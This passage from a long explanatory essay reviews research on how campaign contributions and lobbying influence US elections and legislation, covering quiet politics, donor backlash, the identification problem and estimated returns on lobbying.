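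The last explanation is that researchers don't count all the money. In *Unobserved Contributions and Political Influence*, Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to congressional candidates when a supporter who was one of the country's 1,000 largest donors died. In their latest figures, the candidate's chance of winning fell by about 2.8 percentage points, and by up to 9.5 points in tight races. The size of the donor's own contributions to the candidate did not explain the loss. They report that candidates also lost contributions from other donors and advertising from outside groups, and that the effects were stronger when the donor was famous.

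Companies also have less visible ways to seek influence. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues found in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* that corporate foundations gave more to charities in a legislator's district after the legislator joined a committee that mattered to the company. Such hidden support makes contribution records a poor measure of influence, but nobody has shown that it is large enough to solve Tullock's puzzle. Lobbying, which is much easier to count, adds only about $5 billion a year.

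### What a much larger spender could buy

These explanations have very different implications for someone willing to spend 100 times as much as anyone does now. If legislators mostly follow their voters, their party and their own beliefs, the extra contributions would be wasted. If returns fall rapidly, spending more on the same clause would achieve little, but a donor could spread the money across 100 different clauses, since the first dollars spent on each would have the most effect. This would work only until the donor ran out of clauses that were easy to influence.

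If free riding keeps spending low, a large spender would do better. An investor who owned most of the 100 firms in the earlier example would gladly pay $5 million for the tax break. A big buyer would also benefit if the reason is competition among politicians, at least until its success attracted rivals who bid for the opposite policy. If caps keep spending low, super PACs already offer a legal way around them. A newcomer has less reason for optimism if spending looks low because some support isn't counted. Established donors would then have more influence than the records suggest, and some of that influence comes from reputations and friendships that take time to build.

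Threats would give a large spender the greatest advantage. The same $100 million can threaten many legislators at once, because the donor has to spend it only on those who refuse. An industry with a large election fund, such as crypto, could use it this way. In Chamon and Kaplan's model, raising the limit on what a group can spend always increases its influence, even if the amount it actually spends falls. But the model covers only one group at a time. A rival with an equally large fund could promise to defend anyone the first group attacked, which would make the threat much weaker. Voters also limit what threats can achieve, because a candidate who gives in too far loses the support of people who notice and dislike the policy.

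## The view that money wins when few people are watching

Voters can punish a politician only for decisions they notice, and they never hear of most decisions. People who hold the third view think this explains why political money is more effective on obscure issues than on prominent ones. They also expect money to be effective when it is spent defending existing laws. If they are right, the first two views may each describe a different kind of issue.

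### Quiet politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) studied the rules on hostile takeovers in Europe and Japan. In a hostile takeover, a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Many workers can lose their jobs as a result, but the public rarely pays attention to the rules. Parties and legislatures therefore mostly leave organized managers to write them. Culpepper calls this quiet politics. The book's main finding, stated in the chapter *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up."

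Executive pay, by contrast, is a noisy issue because voters have strong opinions about it. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), Culpepper notes that Swiss business was united on executive pay and immigration and still lost popular votes on both. But the same business associations helped defeat a proposed inheritance tax by arguing, with help from the press, that it would kill small and medium-sized firms. So business can win a noisy fight, but only by persuading the public. Powerful Danish unions, not just businesses, have used quiet politics too.

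Culpepper thinks managers win quiet fights through their lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators, not through campaign donations. Legislators often leave obscure questions to committees of experts that include managers or people chosen by firms. A newcomer with a lot of money could hire lobbyists and experts quickly, but might wait years for this deference.

### Help for legislators who already agree

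Lobbying capacity may matter even if lobbyists never change anyone's mind. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff 2006) starts from facts that are hard to explain if lobbyists are buying votes or winning them by persuasion. Lobbyists concentrate on legislators who already agree with them. Legislators also make time for research and advocacy groups that have no campaign money to offer. And when contributions do seem to buy votes, the price is implausibly low. One study estimated that farm groups could buy a vote on the 1985 farm bill with an extra $180 in contributions.

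Hall and Deardorff argue that legislators don't have time to pursue all their goals. A lobbyist can give an ally research, draft amendments and information about how colleagues are likely to vote. This help lets the ally do more to pursue the same goals.

Suppose a senator has 100 hours of staff time and always spends a fifth of it on farm policy. If a lobbyist saves her staff 20 hours by writing a speech she had already planned to give, she effectively has 120 hours. She spends 24 of them on farm policy instead of 20, so only 4 of the lobbyist's 20 hours advance his cause. A senator who spent half her staff time on farm policy would have put 10 of the 20 hours toward it, which is why lobbyists favor their strongest allies.

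The lobbyist does better by offering help that the legislator's office has to match. If he works one hour for every hour her staff spends on farm policy, and she still gives it 20 staff hours, the issue gets 40 hours of work. She may also move staff from other issues, because each hour they spend on farm policy now achieves twice as much. Hall and Deardorff think real lobbying usually works this way. For example, a lobbyist brings a good idea for an amendment, and the legislator tells an aide to drop what he is doing and work on it.

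This theory fits the finding that contributions seldom change recorded votes, since the extra effort would go into drafting and negotiating before any vote. The theory also predicts that lobbyists favor allies, but that is weaker support because Hall and Deardorff designed it to explain that pattern. A better test is their prediction that lobbying makes allies work harder on an issue but has no such effect on opponents or the undecided. If that is correct, money influences law without controlling it, because it can speed up a cause that someone in office already supports but can do little for a cause with no supporters there. Such help probably matters most on obscure questions, where few others offer the office research.

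### Ninety-eight issues over four years

Many studies of lobbying look at famous disputes or at issues that reached a vote, which are not typical. For *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2008) drew a random sample of organizations from federal lobbying reports, with more active organizations more likely to be chosen. They asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue the lobbyist had worked on. This gave them 98 issues, ranging from trade relations with China to payments for clinical social workers in nursing facilities. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, and followed each issue for four years.

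Policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, or on 58 after four. But when it did change, the change was usually significant (27 of 40 cases) rather than modest (13).

To test whether money decided the outcomes, Baumgartner and colleagues grouped everyone who wanted the same result into a "side" and added up each side's resources. They then counted how often the side with more of a resource got what it wanted. In a talk later that year, *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington* (2008), Baumgartner gave a second count that left out ties and issues with no opposing side.

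| Resource | Side with more of it won (manuscript) | Side with more of it won (later talk) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Campaign contributions | 47% of 64 issues | 50% of 58 |
| Lobbying spending | 52% of 64 | 52% of 58 |
| Business financial resources | 48% of 37 | 53% of 34 |
| Former officials working as lobbyists | 55% of 40 | 63% of 35 |
| High-level allies in government | 45% of 31 | 78% of 23 |

Knowing which side had spent more was about as useful for predicting the winner as tossing a coin. According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5 percent of the difference in success. The figures for high-level allies depend too much on the choice of issues to support a firm conclusion. Former officials, a resource that money can buy, did somewhat better in the second count.

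One reason for the weak results is that money on one side tends to attract money on the other. The correlation between the two sides' resources was about 0.4. Coalitions also mix rich and poor groups. Telephone companies, for example, paid for a campaign to repeal a 3 percent tax on phone service and recruited consumer groups to represent it publicly. Nearly 100 groups backed the repeal and nobody organized against it, but it still failed.

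Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance in resources. Defenders of existing law who had a large advantage kept the law unchanged in six of seven cases. Challengers with a large advantage got a change in five of twelve, or 42 percent, almost the same as the 41 percent of all issues on which policy changed. Baumgartner and colleagues say that the wealthy side tended to win these 19 issues, but their numbers support this only for defenders.

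Money looks more useful in a statistical model that also accounts for which government officials took a side. For a side defending existing law, moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile in relative resources raised the chance of success over two years from 76 to 94 percent. For challengers, the same move raised the chance of at least a modest change from 17 to 32 percent. These gains are worthwhile for anyone with a lot at stake, but after four years the advantage was weaker for defenders and had vanished for challengers. The president's position mattered more. When the administration wanted a change, the defenders' chance of stopping it within two years fell from 88 to 29 percent.

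The study provides less support for the idea that money does better when few people are watching. Policy changed on 9 of the 29 least salient issues and on 19 of the 34 most salient. The difference is not statistically significant, and it concerns how often policy changed, not how often the richer side won. If the difference is real, low salience mainly protects existing law, whichever side that law favors. The sample also probably missed many of the least salient issues, because the lawyers and engineers who handle a company's minor regulatory problems often don't have to register as lobbyists. The study is therefore weakest on the issues where money should have the most influence according to this view.

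Mark Smith's research on the US Chamber of Commerce is more direct evidence that public opinion limits business. He looked at more than 2,000 issues on which the Chamber took a position and found, according to American Affairs, that it tended to lose unless the public agreed with it. Issues that unite the business community are often ones voters notice, which gives politicians a reason to resist. A lack of funds doesn't explain the losses, since the Chamber spent $31 million on lobbying in 2006.

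### Past money in present law

Baumgartner and colleagues allow that money may still have power, because existing law is the result of earlier fights and may already favor the people who had the most money at the time. Their example is student loans. When they wrote, banks issued many of these loans and charged a fee, while the federal government guaranteed repayment. Students paid more than they would have paid to borrow directly from the government, and the banks took no risk. To keep this arrangement, the banks only needed Congress to leave the law alone, which it did until 2010.

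In his talk, Baumgartner put the argument in the form of two equations:

policy = power + chance

change in policy = change in power + chance

Suppose law reflects who is powerful, apart from some random variation. The balance of power hardly moves over a few years, so changes in the law during that time would come almost entirely from chance. A researcher who studied those years would find that the richer side won about half the time, even if wealth had already determined most of the law.

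This is a good reason not to read the 50 percent figures as proof that money doesn't matter, but it isn't evidence that money does. Baumgartner assumed the first equation for the sake of argument. His team measured changes in law, not how the law they started with came about, and that law also reflects past elections, parties and public opinion. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) used a similar idea to reconcile these results with Gilens's findings on interest groups. In its account, a few entrenched groups at the top tend to get their way, while the rest of the money on each side cancels out.

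The equations are more encouraging for someone with a new fortune, because new money is a change in power and should eventually change policy. But Baumgartner expects this only over the long term, and only from interests that stay mobilized. Established groups would also have time to respond.

### Does visible money provoke resistance?

In a stronger version of the third view, voters turn against the money itself, so a donor can hurt a candidate by helping him openly. Survey experiments offer some support. In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky tested how people responded to an outside group's attack advertisement. People who were also told about the group's donors supported the attacked candidate more, although the effect seemed to depend on how the researchers presented the information.

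Their follow-up, *Attacks without Consequence?* (2015), suggests why donors still use outside groups. A candidate could do better by letting a group attack his opponent than by attacking her himself, most likely because many voters didn't connect him with the group's advertisement. Voters can discount an advertisement based on its funding only if they know who paid for it, and in a real campaign someone usually has to spend money to tell them.

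In April 2025, Wisconsin elected a justice to its Supreme Court in the most expensive judicial election in American history, at close to $100 million. Elon Musk and groups he funded spent more than $20 million to help the conservative candidate, Brad Schimel, and at a rally in Green Bay Musk gave two voters checks for $1 million each. Democrats made Musk a central target of their campaign, and the liberal candidate, Susan Crawford, won by 10 points.

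Musk's money failed to win the seat, but it is much less clear whether it cost Schimel votes, as many people concluded. The liberal candidate for the same court had won by 11 points in 2023, without Musk in the race. Crawford also had tens of millions of dollars behind her, so the race did not pit money against voters. However, the Democratic-backed candidate for state schools superintendent won by only about 6 points on the same day in 2025. Crawford's larger margin might reflect anger at Musk, but it might also reflect the candidates or the attention that the court race received.

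James Talarico, a Democrat, used the same strategy in the 2026 Senate race in Texas. He had campaigned against the very rich from the start, and in February he bought a Super Bowl advertisement saying that billionaires own politicians, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Democrat Talarico Buys Super Bowl Ad to Slam Billionaires* (2026). In the fall, Musk gave a huge sum to a group supporting Talarico's Republican opponent, Ken Paxton. On October 22, less than two weeks before the election, Talarico released an advertisement in which he stood before screens playing attacks on him. Its message to Musk was that Texas was not for sale. In a post reproduced in Corky's *Talarico on Musk's Money Dump* (2026), his campaign said that Musk had paid for nearly all of the attacks and that Paxton would "owe him everything" if he won.

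Talarico won, becoming the first Democrat elected to the Senate from Texas since 1988, as Cobler (2026) reported in *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*. The advertisement used an opponent's financial advantage as an argument against him, as the backlash theory predicts, but whether it changed the result is much less clear.

The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that polls already had Talarico about even with Paxton in early June, more than two months before Musk's super PAC first spent money on the race. Paxton was also an unusually weak candidate. Radcliffe (2026), in *James Talarico beats Ken Paxton in Texas Democratic breakthrough*, points to Paxton's scandals, which put off some moderate Republicans, and to Talarico's appeal to churchgoing voters. Musk's other Senate candidates also lost, so a bad year for Republicans seems a more likely explanation for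 Paxton's defeat than one advertisement.

Large donors also tend to give when a candidate is struggling. Paxton had lagged behind Talarico in fundraising, according to the New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Talarico Leans Into Growing Rivalry with Elon Musk* (2026). If donors spend the most on struggling candidates, those candidates will often lose even when the money helps.

Voters also don't always punish a candidate for having rich supporters. During the Democratic primary, Talarico's rival Jasmine Crockett said in an advertisement that a super PAC funded by a billionaire was spending $5.4 million in dark money to support him. The advertisement included the charge that he "doesn't practice what he preaches" (Latin Times, 2026). He still won. Donald Trump also won in 2024, although Musk's support for him was about as public as political spending can be. Backlash seems to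 depend on whether voters already dislike the donor and whether the other side can make the donor a central issue.

Donors who expect a backlash can change how they spend. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Sledge describes how the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobbying group, began concealing its election spending, while AI super PACs largely avoided contested races in the general election as public opinion of AI worsened. A donor can also pay for advertisements about crime or the cost of living that never mention what he wants from the government. Voters would then have to learn both who paid and why. Nonprofits that hide donors' names make it harder to learn who paid, and no disclosure rule requires donors to explain why.

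Backlash still matters when donors use these tactics. A donor who stays out of close races gives up the chance to decide them, and hiding takes time and planning. But backlash requires an opponent who gains by exposing the donor. Talarico had a strong reason to tell voters about Musk and the money to do it. Few people have such a reason to buy advertisements about who paid for the lobbyist behind a clause in a tax bill.

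## Why the effect of political money is hard to measure

In 2020, the average House member seeking re-election raised over $2.7 million, while the average challenger raised a little over $400,000. Incumbents in Congress won 96 percent of their races. Some might conclude that the incumbents bought their seats. In *Money's Not Enough* (2022), the Institute for Free Speech, an advocacy group that opposes limits on political spending, argues instead that incumbents have familiar names and existing supporters, which bring in both votes and money. Others might argue that House elections are a poor test of money's influence because money works best when few people are watching.

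The same figures fit all three views because they don't show what would have happened if the incumbents had raised less. Researchers call this the identification problem, the difficulty of showing that money caused an outcome and was not just correlated with it.

### Money that follows success

Suppose there are 100 races, each with a clear favorite, and campaign money doesn't change any votes. The favorites win 90 races and the underdogs win 10. A donor who wants allies in office reads the polls and gives every favorite $1 million.

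| Candidates | Money from the donor | Wins | Wins if the donor had given nothing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 favorites | $100 million | 90 | 90 |
| 100 underdogs | $0 | 10 | 10 |

The donor's candidates won nine races in ten, nine times as many as the candidates he ignored, but his $100 million achieved nothing. We know this only from the last column, which real election records don't have. Slate reported in 2010 that the bigger spender had won 95 percent of House races since 2004. That figure could arise in the same way, and so could the win rate of Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC.

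Money can also look powerful because donors, like the PACs discussed earlier, give to legislators who already agree with them. *Campaign Contributions and Roll-Call Voting in the U.S. House of Representatives* (Grier, Grier and Mkrtchian) gives this as the reason it is hard to treat the link between contributions and votes as causal.

### Money that follows trouble

Candidates also raise and spend more when they are in danger of losing. According to LegBranch's *The who, what, when, where, and why of congressional campaign spending*, candidates in safe seats spend about $500,000 on average, compared with more than $2.5 million in the closest races. This pattern can make useful spending look useless or even harmful. *Campaign Spending*, a 2007 student paper by Lewis, Klein and Keogh that averaged 16 estimates, found that each extra $100,000 spent by an incumbent was associated with a gain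 of 0.13 percentage points for the challenger. This is probably because strong challengers forced incumbents to spend more, not because the spending lost them votes.

Lobbying has the same problem because firms lobby most when they have most at stake. Suppose a drug company triples its lobbying to fight price controls, and Congress passes a weaker version that still reduces its profits. The company would have lobbied more and earned less, although the lobbying might have prevented a much larger loss. Comparing lobbying with profits can also overstate the effect of lobbying, if a firm starts lobbying because Congress has already decided to hand out subsidies.

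Now suppose another donor backs ten struggling candidates. Two would have won without his money, but with it, four win. He has doubled their wins, but six still lose, so his record looks much worse than that of the donor who wasted $100 million on favorites. Whether a candidate wins therefore doesn't show whether the money had an effect.

### Effects that leave no record

Spending by rivals can cancel out. If an advertising campaign is worth three points and both candidates run one, the result will be the same as if neither had. A candidate who stopped advertising would lose three points, but a researcher might conclude that the advertising didn't work. The lobbying coalitions that Baumgartner and colleagues studied often faced opponents with similar resources, so their even record of wins and losses is weak evidence of what money could do without opposition.

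Some of the most valuable decisions may never reach a vote. If a committee chair drops a bill to please a donor, there is no vote for researchers to compare with the donor's contributions. *The Influence of Campaign Contributions on Legislative Policy* (2013) raises this objection to the common conclusion that donors have little influence on legislators' votes. The gap in the evidence is real, but the absence of a vote doesn't prove that a donor had influence, since most bills die without anyone paying to stop them.

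Some potential candidates are also missing from the data. Democracy Matters' *How Freakonomics Gets Campaign Financing Wrong* argues that private funding keeps people and ideas out of politics before voters get a choice. About half of the more than 5,000 people who challenged House incumbents between 1972 and 2006 spent less than $100,000, and only one of those low spenders won, according to the Institute for Free Speech (2009). This could mean that a serious campaign needs a minimum amount of money, or that donors avoid hopeless candidates. Researchers can't determine who else would have run with better funding by comparing only the candidates who did run.

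### Levitt's rematches

In the classic study *The Effects of Campaign Spending in Congressional Elections*, Jacobson found that spending by challengers mattered much more than spending by incumbents in the 1972 and 1974 elections. In the later studies that Lewis and colleagues averaged, an extra $100,000 was associated with about 1.3 more points for the challenger. But a talented challenger attracts both donors and voters, and most of that talent is hard to measure.

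Levitt (1994), in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending*, got around this by studying House races in which the same two candidates met more than once. In simplified form, the result of one race is:

vote share = effect × spending + candidates' appeal + other causes

Subtracting the first race from the second gives:

change in vote share = effect × change in spending + change in other causes

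Comparing the two races removes the effect of the candidates' appeal, provided it stayed the same. Levitt's estimates of the effect of challenger spending were about a tenth the size of earlier ones, and he concluded that spending by either candidate made very little difference. An extra $100,000 was worth about 0.33 percentage points, according to Econlib (2014). In an interview for Freakonomics' *Does Money Really Buy Elections?* (2012), Levitt said that doubling a candidate's spending would win only an extra one percent of the vote.

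One objection is that rematches are unusual, since the loser has to want to run again. Milyo (2013) reports in *Campaign Spending and Electoral Competition* that he had tested this objection with more years of data and a correction for how the races were selected, and that Levitt's conclusion held. The design still can't account for changes in a candidate's appeal between races. If a challenger becomes better known after the first race and raises more money for the second, votes that came from the publicity are counted as an effect of the money.

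Other good designs also produce small effects, though the sizes differ. In a 2009 study, Thomas Stratmann compared races within the same district and adjusted for local advertising prices. Alan Gerber's 1998 study of Senate races used differences in spending that came from candidates' personal wealth and from the race for the state's other Senate seat. Milyo applied all three sets of estimates to the most competitive House races of 2012, where the average incumbent and the outside groups supporting her spent about $4.6 million. The last row of the table extends his calculation to estimate the effect of doubling that sum.

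| Extra spending for the incumbent | Levitt | Stratmann | Gerber |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $5,000 | 0.001 points | 0.003 points | 0.006 points |
| $100,000 | 0.017 points | 0.067 points | 0.125 points |
| $1 million | 0.15 points | 0.61 points | 1.14 points |
| $4.6 million | 0.5 points | 2.1 points | 4.0 points |

Levitt's effect per $100,000 is much smaller here than in his own study because the formula assumes diminishing returns, and these campaigns already had a lot of money. Milyo concludes that the effects are modest to negligible. That is true for a PAC giving $5,000 whichever study is right, but on Gerber's estimate, a donor who matched everything already spent on a candidate could turn a 47–53 loss into a 51–49 win. On Levitt's, the candidate would still lose clearly. The formula may not hold for such large sums, and it treats outside groups' advertising as equal to the candidate's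 own.

The strongest dissent comes from Ferguson, Jorgensen and Chen (2016), in *How Money Drives US Congressional Elections*. They found that in nearly every congressional election from 1980 to 2014, a party's share of the vote rose in almost a straight line with its share of the money. They accept that popularity attracts money, but argue that this explains only part of the pattern. In 1994, Republicans won the House after a surge of donations. Betting odds showed that few people had expected them to win, so the donors could not simply have been backing a sure winner.

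This is useful evidence, but donors didn't need to expect a Republican majority to see that particular Democrats were vulnerable. Ferguson and colleagues also used a statistical method that estimates the effect of money without identifying an outside cause of spending. The estimated effect was only slightly smaller, but this result depends on assumptions that are hard to check. Their work is a good reason not to treat Levitt's estimate as settled, though the straight-line relationship between money and votes would also appear if donors mostly gave to candidates they expected to do well.

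Results may also differ by place. Cagé and Bekkouche found that higher spending per voter consistently raised candidates' vote shares in French local and legislative elections, though much less for the extreme right. Stratmann (2003), in *Tainted Money?*, found that spending won more votes in American states that limited contributions than in states that didn't. He suggests that voters distrust advertisements when they suspect the candidate has promised favors to pay for them. But this doesn't easily explain Levitt's result, because federal law limited contributions too.

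### Money that changes by accident

Levitt compared the same candidates across elections, while other researchers look for changes in money that were unrelated to who was likely to win. A law that changes only in some places can provide these. When the Supreme Court rejected federal limits on campaign spending in 1976, its reasoning also ended limits on state races in 26 states. Harvey (2020) compared changes in Republican success and extremism in those states with changes elsewhere. If Republicans had gained five points in the 26 states and three points in the others, the estimated effect of the ruling would be two points. This method assumes that both groups of states would have changed by the same amount without the ruling, which might be wrong if, for example, Republicans recovered from the Watergate scandal faster in some states than in others.

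Committee assignments offer another source, because donors give more to members who gain power over their industry. A new assignment can then serve as an instrument, meaning something that affects the vote only by changing spending. Milyo studied changes in House members' committee power and in campaign finance law, and found that they significantly raised incumbents' spending but did not change their vote shares. But a powerful committee seat may also win votes by helping a member secure projects for the district. Incumbents with more money may also campaign less hard, which would hide the effect of the spending.

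The close-election studies described earlier, which measured what donors gain when their candidate wins, assume that luck decides very close races. Those that use share prices also assume that investors know about the political connection and value it correctly. If investors already expected the result, the price will barely move even if the connection is valuable.

Field experiments need fewer assumptions because researchers choose at random who receives a campaign's message. Gerber ran five with real campaigns between 1999 and 2002, covering 164,220 households. According to J-PAL's *Does Campaign Spending Work in the United States?*, mail from incumbents had no effect in three general elections but raised one incumbent's margin by 2.7 percent in a congressional primary, where voters couldn't rely on party labels. Mail from a challenger for mayor improved his margin by one vote for every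 12 households that received it.

Gerber argues in *Does campaign spending work?* that the results for incumbents are weak because those who want to be sure of winning, rather than to win by more, will spend heavily as insurance even when the money adds few votes. The experiments also tested only mail, in a handful of races. USC Schaeffer Center's *The Price of Votes* compares small campaign experiments to testing ibuprofen with a few milligrams instead of a normal 200-milligram pill. A randomized experiment that finds no effect from a few leaflets can't show what $50 million of advertising would do.

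### Contributions and roll-call votes

Research on legislators' votes went through a similar correction. Roscoe and Jenkins (2005) combined more than 350 tests from over 30 studies in *A Meta‐Analysis of Campaign Contributions' Impact on Roll Call Voting*. Tests that accounted for legislators' ideology were less likely to find that contributions mattered, as we would expect if donors mostly give to allies. Roscoe and Jenkins still concluded that contributions affected about a third of votes, more than Ansolabehere and colleagues' earlier count of similar research suggests. In *Some talk*, Stratmann (2005) also disputed the conclusion that contributions make no difference.

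Chance alone can't explain a figure that high, because if contributions never mattered and the tests were sound, only about one test in 20 would find an effect at the usual standard of significance. But the tests may not fully account for what legislators already believed, and selective publication may also raise the figure. Researchers may be more likely to publish a finding that money bought a vote than a finding of no effect, because it makes a more exciting paper. Small studies make this worse, because their estimates are imprecise and only unusually large ones reach significance. The preference can also reverse once a surprising null result like Levitt's becomes famous. Unpublished results are hard to find, so it's hard to estimate how much selective publication distorts the average.

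Some researchers have looked at the timing of contributions instead. In a statement published by the Campaign Legal Center, Stratmann cites his finding that dairy contributions from 1983 to early 1985 influenced a House vote late in 1985. The money came first, so it can't have been a reward for that vote, but the donors may already have known which members supported them.

*Vote Buying in the US Congress* tests for another sign of influence. A group that pays for votes should buy just enough to pass a bill, so the number of bills should jump just above the threshold for passage. The study links narrowly passed House bills to well-timed contributions, and ZEW's *Interest Groups in the US Influence Voting Behaviour on Contested Bills* reports that donations rose around the dates of close votes in election years. These patterns are more informative than a simple link between money and votes.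 But party leaders also gather just enough votes to pass a bill, and donors may give to allies who need support during a close vote.

Newer work also covers more than PACs. Canes-Wrone and Miller, in *Out-of-District Contributors and Representation in the US House of Representatives*, found that members' votes respond to the policy preferences of individual donors. Lalisse (2022), in *Measuring the Impact of Campaign Finance on Congressional Voting*, used contribution records and the text of bills to predict votes in Congress with more than 90 percent accuracy. Such predictions could be accurate even if money changed no votes, because a legislator's donors reveal a lot about her existing views.

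Comparing legislators who received a firm's money with those who didn't can also make the money's influence look too small. *Either with Us or Against Us* found that members of Congress were more likely to side with firms that favored their party, even when those firms had given nothing to their own campaigns. This party effect was larger than the effect of receiving money directly. If a firm's donations to a party influence all of its members, recipients and non-recipients will vote alike, and comparing them will show no effect.

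## What do firms gain from lobbying?

Firms often lobby for benefits with a monetary value, such as a lower tax bill or a federal grant, so researchers can sometimes compare what a firm spent with what it got. Their estimates of the return range from about 140 percent to 22,000 percent. The estimates differ mostly because researchers make different assumptions about what would have happened without the lobbying.

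### The 2004 tax holiday

The American Jobs Creation Act of 2004 briefly let US companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of the usual 35 percent. Companies had to disclose how much they brought back, and Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, used these disclosures to calculate what lobbying for the tax holiday had earned. According to the figures quoted in *$283M Lobbying Cost; $62B Benefit; ROI = 22,000%* (2009), 93 companies that lobbied for it brought home $208 billion. The lower rate saved them $62.5 billion, and they had spent $282.7 million on lobbying:

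$62.5 billion ÷ $282.7 million ≈ $221 per dollar

This is the source of the widely quoted return of 22,000 percent. Some companies had even higher returns. Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and gained more than $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009).

This calculation assumes that Congress would not have passed the tax holiday without lobbying. *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004* (Chen, Gunny and Ramanna, 2014) describes other reasons Congress had to cut corporate taxes that year. The World Trade Organization had ruled an American export subsidy illegal, and the European Union was charging tariffs on American goods that would rise every month until Congress repealed the subsidy. Repeal would save the Treasury about $50 billion, and politicians facing an election were looking for ways to use that money to help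 business. If lobbying raised the holiday's chance of passing from 50 to 60 percent, for example, it would have been worth a tenth of $62.5 billion, or about $22 per dollar spent on lobbying.

The calculation also assumes that the companies would otherwise have brought the same profits home and paid the full tax rate on them. They could instead have left the money abroad, where the United States did not tax it until it came back.

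Companies that didn't lobby for the tax holiday benefited too. They brought home about $90 billion, which would have saved them roughly $27 billion in tax at the same discount. Any one of the 93 lobbying companies could probably have left the lobbying to the others and still benefited, so the gain from its own lobbying may have been close to zero.

This campaign also succeeded. If ten coalitions had each spent $283 million on a similar tax break and only one had won, the return across all ten would have been $22 per dollar instead of $221. In a story on the 22,000 percent figure, the public radio station WFIT (2012) reported that some companies probably lose money on lobbying. In 2011, Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and others began a campaign for a second tax holiday. They spent $760,000 and gave up in March 2012 after finding little support in Congress. Mazza told The Christian Science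 Monitor that nobody knows whether the 2004 return was normal.

Chen and colleagues tried to improve on the simple division by estimating the return on an extra dollar of lobbying. They compared 511 politically active companies that had foreign operations, using the ideology of each company's closest ally in Congress as an instrument. A company with a conservative ally should need to lobby less for a tax cut, because the ally already wants one. They found that an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with about $32 million in tax savings, roughly a seventh of the earlier figure. They regard even this as an upper bound.

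The estimate is still hard to interpret. Companies with conservative allies may differ in other ways, such as being in industries with larger foreign profits. The law also gave every company the same rate, so it is unclear how a company's own extra lobbying could have increased its tax saving.

### Tiny changes in the odds

*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) follows 538 energy policies proposed in Congress in 2007 and 2008, of which 45 became law, to avoid studying only winners. Kang tracked individual policies because policies often outlive the bills that first contained them. For example, a tax credit for solar energy appeared in an energy bill that failed, then became law as part of the bank bailout.

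Lobbying reports don't show how much a firm spent on each policy. Kang estimated this with a model in which four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) compete, and each spends money on a policy until the last dollar only just pays for itself. On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by about 0.05 percentage points, or one chance in 2,000. Yet it earned the coalitions 137 to 152 percent, because the policies were worth so much to them. In simplified form:

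return = (change in chance × value of policy − spending) ÷ spending

The average policy was worth about $800 million to the coal coalition, which spent about $300,000 on each policy it lobbied on. If that spending raised its chance of getting the outcome it wanted by 0.09 percentage points, the expected gain would be $720,000. Subtracting the $300,000 leaves an average profit of $420,000, a return of 140 percent, even though the lobbying would change the outcome less than once in a thousand attempts.

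Kang also estimated how the effect grows with spending. The second column of the table shows her results for a coalition that lobbies alone for a policy that would otherwise have no chance of passing. The last two columns apply these results to a policy worth $800 million.

| Spent on one policy | Added chance of passing | Expected gain | Gain per dollar spent |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $1,000 | 0.005 points | $40,000 | $40 |
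| $66,000 | 0.017 points | $136,000 | $2.06 |
| $3 million | 0.050 points | $400,000 | $0.13 |

Spending 3,000 times as much makes the effect only ten times as large. A coalition that spent $3 million would lose most of it, even though the first $1,000 brought in more than it cost.

Spending $3 million against a policy that was otherwise certain to pass lowered its chance of passing by 1.2 percentage points, more than 20 times the effect of spending the same amount in support. This fits the earlier finding by Baumgartner and colleagues that money did more for defenders of existing law, since opponents need to stop a proposal at only one stage, while supporters have to get it through all of them. But the size of the difference depends on the model, and the difference may disappear under another formula for the effect of spending.

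The high average return also depends partly on the model. If coalitions keep spending until the last dollar only breaks even, and earlier dollars achieved much more, the average return has to be well above zero. Kang could check one part of the model against real figures. The model estimated that a typical renewable energy policy was worth $770 million to the renewables coalition, close to the average of $736 million that Congress authorized in 27 policies with a stated budget, most of them for renewables. The estimates for other industries are harder to check, and the range for the average value of a policy to the coal coalition runs from $195 million to $5.3 billion.

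### A climate bill that failed

The Waxman–Markey bill would have limited US greenhouse gas emissions and required companies to hold permits for their emissions. It passed the House in 2009 but failed in the Senate the next year. Meng reports in *Political lobbying and climate policy* that companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the bill, about 14 percent of all lobbying spending in those two years.

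In a 2019 study, Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated what that money achieved. They first gauged how much each company stood to gain or lose by comparing its share price with betting odds on whether the United States would adopt such a policy. If a company's shares fell by 1 percent whenever the odds rose by 10 percentage points, for example, investors expected the policy to reduce the company's value by about 10 percent.

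Meng and Rode then compared these stakes with what each company spent. Companies that expected to gain from the bill spent more than those that expected to lose, but the losers' lobbying was more effective, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. Meng and Rode calculated that lobbying as a whole cut the bill's chance of passing from 55 to 42 percent, at an expected cost to society of $60 billion in climate damage. An earlier version of the study, summarized by Rode, estimated that the companies earned an average return of more than 400 percent.

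An effect of 13 points is about 240 times the average that Kang found. Companies spent far more on this bill than on an ordinary energy policy, but that explains only part of the difference. If all $700 million had gone to opposing a bill with a 55 percent chance of passing, Kang's formula would predict a drop of only about 3 points. So the two studies' estimates of how well lobbying works also differ.

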